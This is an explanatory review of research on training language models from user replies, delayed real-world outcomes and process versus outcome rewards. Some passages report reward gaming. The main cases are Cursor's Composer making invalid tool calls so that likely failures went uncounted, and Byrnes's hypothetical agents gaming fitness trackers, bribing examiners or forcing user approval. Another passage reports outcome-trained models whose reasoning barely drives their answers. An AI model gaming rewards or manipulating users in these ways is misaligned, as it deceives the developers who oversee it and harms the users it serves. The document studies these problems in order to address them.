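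In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request with feedback, 5% repeated one without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were new requests, including those that opened conversations.

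In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked feedback by hand in a small sample of WildChat conversations and found it in 30 of the 34 second messages from users. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The simplest way to train on these messages is to make answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. When Liu and colleagues tried this on two small models, one got worse on a benchmark of difficult requests. They also had a stronger model rewrite the answers that drew complaints, and trained on the rewrites. Rewrites that took the complaint into account led to better results on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse ones on difficult requests in all four. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make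 a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, introduced a method that needs no rewrites, labels or reward model. It has four steps:

1. Developers take a prompt, the assistant's answer and the user's next message from a log.
2. They add the next message to the prompt, with a note telling the model to use it as guidance.
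3. The model calculates how probable each token of the old answer is, with and without the added message.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the added message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

The signal for each token is

log p(token | prompt, follow-up, earlier tokens) − log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Over the whole answer, these signals add up to log p(answer | prompt, follow-up) − log p(answer | prompt).

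In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." With illustrative probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
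| is | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The total is −3.36, so the reply makes the whole answer about 29 times less probable. Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer, including the "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, this signal equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as statistical evidence about what the answer was. Under that assumption, a complaint about extra words would raise the probability of the wordy answer, because such a complaint is evidence that the answer was wordy. The method works on complaints because the model treats them as instructions, a case the proof does not cover.

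The researchers trained on WildFeedback, about 20,000 WildChat conversations chosen for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 provided about 50,000 replies to learn from. They also trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
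|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on open-ended requests and lost 1.2 on maths and coding. As a check, the researchers trained it to imitate the logged answers, which came from older GPT models. Its open-ended score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers does not explain the gains. The researchers did not compare their method with other ways of learning from follow-ups.

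*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a benchmark with simulated users. Rescoring raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered another's from 49.8 to 48.7. The paper's own method raised the scores to 55.9 and 53.2. It first splits each user reply into parts and handles them differently. A factual correction applies to every good answer, so the model learns it as a default. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional preference, and a second part of the system learns when to apply it, because otherwise one user's taste could become the default for everyone. A request for an unrelated poem gives no information about the first answer, so the model learns nothing about that answer from it.

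Li and colleagues also found that simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks, while real users did so in about 50%. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate what a developer would gain from real conversations.

Rescoring also depends on whether the model can recognise its mistake after seeing the reply. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a related method in which a model writes hints about its own failed attempts. About a third of the hints were wrong or empty. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a similar comparison to train its coding agent Composer 2.5, but with a short hint about the desired behaviour instead of a user's message.

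### When learning on the job helps and when it harms

A deployed model that trains on its users' reactions every night could accumulate small errors. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with a very small language model that attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. Without any training, it scored about 14.

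| Judge of the day's attempts | Average score on day 14 | Course of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | One run lasted a year and ended at 61 |
| The model itself | 27 | The average was 55 on day 7, then fell |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23 | In separate year-long runs, the average fell to 5 |
| A separate model that often took polite thanks for success | 23 | Two runs reached 55 and 57, and three fell to between 0 and 3 |
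| A separate model that waited for a clear verdict | 45 | Four runs reached 53 to 60 and one fell to 0 |

The simulated users in the last two rows were more realistic than those in the other rows, and were often polite when the model failed. In the three runs that collapsed in the fourth row, the model had bought nothing, but the user had thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge counted this as success. One to three such lessons on the first night were enough to make a run collapse.

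Of the 20 shop runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. The first night offered at most six lessons, so a single failure could make up most of the training.

The four successful runs in the last row later declined, falling to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, because other runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

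In a second benchmark, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers could not see the database that recorded whether it had done what they asked. The judge correctly recognized when customers thanked the model, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the larger of two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes instead also lowered its score, to 13%. Most of that training material came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and Kongsilp suspects that this narrowed its skills.

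In these tests, learning from users worked only while the judge filtered out failures and users could see whether the task had succeeded. The renter often cannot tell whether it has, for example when they thank the assistant for a claim about deposits that they cannot check.

The shop tasks also tested a narrow skill. When the true outcome was used to judge the model's attempts, the share of test tasks in which it completed a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Larger models may be better at judging themselves, and real users may be more or less polite than simulated ones.

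### What programmers accept, keep and delete

People also react without writing anything. A programmer can accept a suggested line of code, ignore it or delete it later. Cursor has trained models on such behaviour. Its editor is now called Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trained the model that suggests code as people type. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

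0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is therefore positive only when p is above 25%. At 40% it is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Cursor's system handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect data on it within two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

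Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Those measures are close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself was better.

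Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures would not count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It noticed the second through monitoring and changed the reward.

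The developers argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to finish their work. That holds for failures the users notice, but a programmer may accept and keep code with a security flaw that nobody finds for months.

### Silence, mistakes and manipulation

Developers have to decide what it means when a user doesn't react, and their choices differ. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, although the user may only have stopped to think. *WildReward* (2026), which uses follow-up messages to train reward models, treats "Okay, next question" as neutral, but lets the labeller change the grade if the answer itself looks good or poor. The label may then reflect the labeller's opinion more than the user's. Kongsilp's most cautious judge learned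 nothing from users who moved on without comment. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, rescoring produced signals close to zero from unrelated messages, and occasionally slightly positive ones.

A detailed reply can mislead too. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of correcting the answer, and that users' goals change. If the renter decides to live with a friend and asks for larger flats, that does not make the earlier advice about small ones wrong.

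People who complain also differ from people who leave. The 6,000 WildFeedback conversations without a follow-up added nothing to the model's training, whether the users were delighted or had given up. Suppose an assistant gives 100 users a badly formatted answer and another 100 an incorrect legal rule about deposits. If 60 of the first group complain and only three of the second do, the training data will contain 20 times as many corrections for the formatting as for the law.

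Some users who complain are mistaken. Suppose the assistant correctly says that a landlord may not keep the whole deposit to repaint one wall, and the renter replies "Yes, they can." If the model defers to the renter when it rescores its answer, it assigns the correct words a lower probability, and training then makes it less likely to give later users the correct answer.

Other users mislead the model on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that people in one dataset often praised a model for harmful answers it should have refused to give, partly to encourage more of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that rescoring cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest developers could add principles to the rescoring prompt to guide how the model interprets a reply, but they did not test this.

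### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models, but users of an ordinary product may not expect a complaint about a landlord to become training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on conversations could leak private information, and ask that others use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how developers use such data.

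Code raises the same concern for companies. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry at Cursor in 2026, while SpaceX was buying the company. Kongsilp's approach would reduce this risk because a model small enough to train on a phone or laptop can learn from its user's conversations without sending them elsewhere.

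### Reactions that come before the result

Even an honest, well-informed reply usually comes before the results are known, as does a rating given the same day. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A test can fail in that time, but customers often take longer to find a bug. Cursor's developers expect feedback to become less frequent and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

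Kongsilp proposes learning from users' later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. Users don't do these things out of politeness, and their actions can reveal failures they couldn't see at first. If the renter leaves the canal flat after two months, that is stronger evidence about the advice than a thank-you on the day, but the developer has to wait for it.

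## Training on outcomes that arrive late

Outcome signals don't depend on anyone's opinion. Examples include the renter's repair record, a completed booking, software that keeps working, a shop's takings and a patient's recovery.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn mainly from such signals. Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. If every rater thinks the hill flat is overpriced, training steers the model away from it, even if its tenants do well. Silver and Sutton would instead reward a health assistant for changes in heart rate, sleep and activity, and a tutor for exam results.

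The main example of success in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. But a proof checker gives a clear result immediately, while the results of a health assistant's advice may take months to appear and still be ambiguous.

Silver and Sutton also accept some human reports as rewards, such as a user saying that a cake was tasty or that a headache has eased. These reports are hindsight feedback, since the user has experienced the result. Their list of possible signals even includes "likes", which are ratings.

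### Choosing what to measure

Someone still has to choose which records to use as rewards. An assistant rewarded for low repair bills might recommend an expensive new building an hour from work to every renter. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, then adjusts the mix when the user is dissatisfied. A little human feedback could then guide much more learning from records. But this makes user feedback the top-level goal, so a user who is content with a bad result would leave the wrong mix in place.

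Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent can game any of these signals. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner, and if it depends on the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to approve. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mix of signals doesn't help if every available mix rewards something harmful.

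This argument is mostly about future agents that can plan around attempts to correct them. Byrnes accepts that, for now, developers can notice bad behaviour, change the reward and train again. Cursor did this when Composer avoided penalties for failures by making invalid calls.

### Ninety days in a simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a test in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. Each morning for 90 days, the agent starts afresh with the business's records and its own notes. It orders stock and decides whether to cover shortages with emergency purchases, which cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price. In some versions, regular customers react to shortages by ordering less over the following weeks. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut a customer's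 orders by two thirds. The score is the profit for the whole quarter.

Sixteen models completed 859 quarters. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795. Bansal and colleagues also examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages. The agents connected falling orders with their own shortfalls in 69 of these quarters. In just 12 of those 69, they protected all six regular customers within three days of noting the connection.

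The researchers then tried to improve an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. First, they studied records from four training businesses and wrote better instructions, including a rule to cover regular customers' shortages from the first day. Second, they used reinforcement learning, restarting quarters that stronger models had played from a morning between day 60 and day 85 and letting Qwen finish each one four times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it beat the original run's profit and 0 otherwise.

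| Average profit per quarter | Business used for development | Unseen test business |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | −$8,599 | Not tested |
| New instructions | $1,216 | −$5,984 |
| New instructions and reinforcement learning | $2,419 | −$4,495 |

On the development business, the instructions added $9,815 and reinforcement learning added $1,203. Part of the first gain came from avoiding crashes, because the model failed to finish 22% of its quarters with the original instructions, and each unfinished quarter scored −$25,000. That gain was also measured on the same business the researchers had used to refine the instructions. The gain from reinforcement learning depended on a single unfinished quarter. Among completed quarters, the trained model earned $859 less than the untrained one.

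On the test business, reinforcement learning added $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. But the trained model behaved more consistently. It withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter instead of about six times, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters instead of three.

These results do not show that instructions work better than outcomes, because the researchers took some of their rules from recorded outcomes. The researchers could read months of records and work out why a business had lost money, while reinforcement learning had only a one-bit result from each of 64 attempts. On the development business, the last two rules raised profit by $10,616 in quarters when customers reacted to shortages but lowered it by $9,346 in normal quarters.

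### A verdict or a correction

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an explanation adds to a bare result. Their agent handled each of 97 requests from simulated bank customers four times. After each conversation, it wrote a lesson in a memory it could search later. The researchers did not retrain the model.

In one version, the agent learned only whether the bank's database had ended up in the correct state. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. A control version could search the bank's policies like the others but kept no memory.

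| Results with Mistral Large | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Tasks solved that the control never solved, out of 84 | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt | Not reported | 88% | 65% |

A correction identifies an approach that works, while a verdict of failure only rules one out. The agent that received only verdicts was better at repeating its successes, perhaps because it had found those solutions itself. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%, but the researchers did not test that model with verdicts alone.

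The renter's repair record is like a verdict on the flat they chose, because it contains no information about the flat they turned down. A correction has to come from someone who knows the right answer, so using corrections means relying on human judgement again.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version once. They gave their agent the same tasks repeatedly, so the experiment does not show whether what it learned helps with new kinds of request. The agent also received correct feedback after every conversation, whereas the researchers say real signals are "late, missing, or wrong".

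### Predicting damage from recorded effects

Recorded outcomes can also train a world model. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes to code. A change may pass all of the programmer's own tests and still break another program that depends on the code. To find such failures, the researchers restored a software system to the same state several times, made a different change each time, and ran the dependent programs to see which ones broke.

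The researchers trained a small language model on 360 of these records. In 40 new tasks, the model had to list the programs that a change would affect and choose which to update in advance. It identified 59% of the affected programs, up from 44% before training, and the average number left broken per task fell from 0.60 to 0.36. On real software libraries, it identified 50%, up from 28%, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

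The score subtracted 0.25 for each broken program and 0.05 for each update, so an update was worthwhile if the program had more than a 20% chance of breaking. Training raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.77 on simulated systems and from 0.45 to 0.61 on real libraries. If both settings used the same scoring, most of the gain on real libraries came from fewer unnecessary updates.

Su and colleagues did not compare this with ordinary fine-tuning on similar tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from learning about consequences. In a related test, running a lightweight check on every dependent program worked better than relying on predictions. Prediction is most useful when checks are slow or expensive, as they are for a tenancy. But the researchers could restore a software system and try another change, which isn't possible with a tenancy.

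### Delay, credit and other causes

A developer who waits six months for results may have replaced the model several times by then, but early results can mislead. Suppose 30% of tenancies eventually go wrong, spread evenly over a year. After three months, only 7.5% have gone wrong, so a developer who counts the rest as successes underestimates the risk by a factor of four. Developers can compare old and new advice fairly by looking at tenancies of the same age, but they still have to wait for the later failures.

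When a result does arrive, the developer has to work out which decisions caused it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. SMB Bench produces one profit figure for 90 mornings, and the agent can take up to 60 actions each morning. Suppose one decision adds £20 to the final profit, and everything else makes that profit vary with a standard deviation of £140. The developer would need about 400 results with the decision and 400 without it for the £20 effect to equal two standard errors.

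Larger effects are also hard to confirm. If results varied as much as they did for SMB Bench's test business, a gain of $1,489 would equal two standard errors after about 28 quarters per version, which is seven years of data from a single real business.

Bansal and colleagues reduced the problem by running the simulation four times from each starting morning. The four attempts had the same past and the same future luck, so differences in profit came from the agent's decisions after that morning. But this training covered only the last 5 to 30 mornings, so it could not directly reward a better decision on day 10. At eight of the 16 starting points, all four attempts got the same reward, so the model could not learn from them.

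*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents on immediate consequences instead of final rewards. The agent tries alternatives to an expert's actions and learns to predict the result of each, such as an error message after an invalid date. It then trains on the expert's actions. In eight test environments, this improved results by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points over training on the expert's actions alone. However, Zhang and colleagues note that immediate consequences do not always reveal success, since a website may accept a form without showing whether every field is correct.

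Outcomes also have causes other than the advice. Suppose an assistant recommends dry flats on hills mainly to renters with asthma, and the record shows who later saw a doctor about their breathing.

| | Hill flat | Canal flat |
|---|---|---|
| Renters with asthma who see a doctor | 40% | 60% |
| Other renters who see a doctor | 10% | 15% |
| Share of renters who have asthma | 80% | 10% |
| All renters who see a doctor | 34% | 19.5% |

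The hill flat is better for both groups but looks worse overall, because it attracts people who were already more likely to need a doctor. A model trained on the bottom row would learn to recommend damp flats. Developers can correct for asthma if they know who has it, but they may not know about other differences.

Random assignment also deals with unknown differences, because it makes the groups similar on average. Developers can randomise between two reasonable pieces of advice, but they cannot ethically give people advice they expect to be harmful. Even an experiment may end too early to measure later effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI tools increased an online retailer's sales without worsening return rates or customer ratings, but the researchers had no data on whether customers bought again.

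### When most people never report

Suppose 1,000 users follow an assistant's advice and 300 of them are harmed. If 20% of the harmed users and 2% of the other 700 report back, the developer receives 60 bad reports and 14 good ones. Bad reports then make up 81% of the total, although 30% of the users were harmed.

A developer who knows the reporting rates can correct for this by dividing each number of reports by its rate:

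harmed users = 60 / 0.20 = 300

other users = 14 / 0.02 = 700

Each bad report therefore counts five times in training, and each good report counts 50 times. This weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error, because 14 people represent 700. The estimated rate of harm has a standard error of about six percentage points.

Without the reporting rates, we can tell very little from the reports about how many users were harmed. If only 10% of harmed users report, the 60 bad reports imply 600 harmed users, and the 14 good reports come from the remaining 400. But the same 74 reports are compatible with any number of harmed users from 60, if every harmed user reports, to 986, if every unharmed user does.

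Developers seldom know these reporting rates because they would have to know what happened to the people who stayed silent. The rates also vary with the type of harm. Users notice damp more easily than a wrong legal rule, so a rate measured for one would give a false estimate for the other.

A developer can avoid the problem by contacting users at random. If 100 randomly chosen users all answer truthfully, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. That is more precise than an estimate from the 74 volunteered reports would be, even if the reporting rates were known exactly. But some people will not answer, and those who do may be unaware of the harm.

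Sometimes the missing data can be estimated from the records. In SMB Bench, the sales log leaves out customers who found an empty shelf but includes how long the shelf was empty. If a shop sells 9 kg of a product on a day when it was out of stock for 8 of 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 9 × 16/8, or 18 kg, assuming customers arrive at a steady rate. An agent that treats the 9 kg as full demand will order too little again, and the resulting shortages will keep more lost sales out of the log.

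### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by using a surrogate measure, an early result that predicts a late one. A first-month repair, for example, might predict a year of repair bills. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the central condition in 1989. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the final outcome. For advice, this means

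P(late outcome | surrogate, advice) = P(late outcome | surrogate)

Suppose that, in past tenancies, renters who needed a repair in the first month paid £1,000 over the year and the others paid £200. Advice A leads to a first-month repair for 30% of renters and advice B for 10%. The surrogate predicts average bills of £440 for A and £280 for B. But suppose B steers renters towards freshly painted flats, where the paint may hide damp until winter. If renters who follow B and need no first-month repair pay £600, B's average bill is £640. The condition fails because the advice affects later bills in a way that first-month repairs do not reflect.

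In a well-known case from medicine, drugs improved a surrogate measure but made patients more likely to die. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

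Bansal and colleagues had the same problem when they first rewarded their agent for individual decisions about restocking onions. The reward rose during training, but profit over 90 days fell. An order for more onions could look right on the day, but it shared delivery trucks, storage and cash with orders for other products. So they switched to rewarding profit at the end of the quarter.

To check a surrogate, developers need late outcomes for some of the people who received each kind of advice. They also need to repeat the check after training, because a model rewarded for avoiding first-month repairs may learn to recommend fresh paint even if earlier models did not.

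### Trials with both ratings and outcomes

The most direct way to test users' ratings would be to randomly assign people to different AI advisers, collect their ratings the same day, and compare those ratings with recorded outcomes months later. No published trial appears to have done all of this. Liang and colleagues' study of 200 people came close, but its participants were role-playing and learned the outcome within minutes.

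Other studies have some of the necessary features. Akbulut and colleagues used random assignment and daily ratings in their five-day study, but their later measures were mostly self-reports, with no record of how participants' relationships fared. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared AI and human answers to people seeking advice on well-being. It measured how good the answers seemed, and it calls for tests of whether such preferences predict real outcomes. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites a field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues on how generative AI affected the performance of entrepreneurs in Kenya. Experiments like this could show whether ratings predict results if participants also rated each piece of advice when they received it.

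Such a trial would need outcomes for about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 30% to 25%. Luettgau and colleagues' study was nearly that large and lost few participants over two to three weeks, so recruiting enough people is feasible. Keeping in touch with them for a whole tenancy would be harder.

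## Rewarding good results or rewarding good decisions

Even a complete and prompt record of outcomes would partly reflect luck. A renter who takes the damp flat may have no trouble if the winter is dry, and a pipe may burst in the dry flat.

Suppose that good advice works out for 60% of the renters who follow it and poor advice for 50%. A developer pairs one renter from each group. The good advice does better in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and the poor advice in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Both renters get the same result in the other half, so 40% of the pairs that show a difference favour the poor advice. The difference within a pair has a variance of 0.49 (0.24 + 0.25), so the developer needs about 200 pairs (4 × 0.49 / 0.1²) before the 10-point difference equals two standard errors.

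With about 50 pairs of outcomes, the poor advice would look better about 16% of the time, so the results would be roughly as reliable as one comparison from a rater who is wrong that often. Extra ratings would not correct a bias that raters share, such as a preference for confident advice, but 200 pairs of outcomes would probably show which advice is better.

### Outcome bias

Luck also affects judgments made in hindsight. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the result revealed nothing about the quality of the decision. On average, they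 still rated it 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all such cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points.

The students saw both endings, and many remembered their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 adults who each saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most said that outcomes should count, which means many were applying a rule they agreed with. But the 44 who said outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

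The rule is often sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide them. If an assistant may have skipped its check of the landlord's record, a bad tenancy is a reason to suspect that it skipped the check. People also learn about risks from results, since a long run of deaths would suggest that the operation kills more than 8% of patients.

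Luck played no part in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments. With advice about tenancies, people who give feedback in hindsight would reward some advice that turned out well by luck and punish some that turned out badly through bad luck. Telling them to ignore the result may not be enough to prevent this. Developers could instead have one group judge the reasoning without seeing the result, and record the result separately.

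### Judging the reasoning

Process feedback is a judgement of how an assistant reached its answer, so a rater can give it before anyone knows the result. Ought (2022), a research organisation, describes two ways to train an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who can use AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

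Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two arguments for rewarding good decisions. This approach works for tasks without usable outcomes, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and it avoids rewarding powerful systems for gaming an outcome measure. One reader replied that people may make better use of their limited time by defining the desired outcome more precisely.

The first thorough experiments used mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained one model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another on solutions written by people. When each model's final answer was chosen by majority vote over many attempts, the two models got similar shares of answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%).

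Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% of the second model's. The first model's solutions were picked by a reward model trained only on final answers, and the second's by one trained on human judgements of each step. The percentages are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

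The reward model trained only on final answers also agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. A wrong step in school mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn to predict wrong answers by detecting wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expect this to work less well in other domains. Manipulating a user, for example, is a bad step that may lead to a high satisfaction score.

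Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a sample of test problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that process feedback did significantly better than outcome feedback, even when the models were judged by their final answers.

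### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Developers can now get step labels more cheaply than by paying people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Other methods use software that checks formal proofs. Counting correct finishes scores each step by its outcomes, but a model can recover from a wrong step, so a high score doesn't prove that the step was right.

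Some systems learn to check steps without being given step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a small model judge each step of a solution and predict whether the final answer was correct. They rewarded only the prediction about the final answer. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An older model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model.

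The gain was much smaller, from 43.7% to 49.1% accuracy, when the model had to find errors in the work of AI agents such as customer-service assistants. Fan and colleagues' analysis predicts a weaker effect when the outcome does not depend mainly on whether the steps are correct. Choosing a flat to rent is such a case, because a pipe can burst even if the renter reasoned well.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but often chose the answer that people preferred while giving a flawed critique. A model can easily choose the preferred answer by luck, because guessing between two answers succeeds half the time.

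Models trained with outcome rewards can also write reasoning that has little connection to their answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. They then cut its reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, and asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. After training, the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 tasks and was less sufficient for the other model on 17. Many of these tasks did not require written reasoning, and training the model to answer directly worked about as well. A reviewer who approved the reasoning on such a task would learn little about how the model got its answer.

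Process rewards have their own problems. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward fluent but incorrect solutions. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), researchers tried many designs, including AI judges and rules for matching intermediate values, and none helped. A design that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain where a program can check the answer, and process rewards as harder to collect and easier to exploit if developers specify them badly.

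### Combining the two

Several methods therefore use both kinds of feedback:

- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds together a reward for the right answer and rewards for faithful reasoning, such as whether a search agent's reasoning matches what it found.
- *FaithRL* (2026) discourages unsupported steps even when they happen to lead to the right answer. This raised the share of supported steps by 31.1% on tasks like those used in training and by 6.5% on others.
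- *VeriGate* (2026) uses a check of the final answer to control when feedback on steps applies.
- *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses step scores only to compare solutions with similar outcomes. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for their steps, subtracting their average leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from sounding good.

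Yu and colleagues also added rewards for their two measures of reasoning. The reasoning improved, and accuracy stayed about the same.

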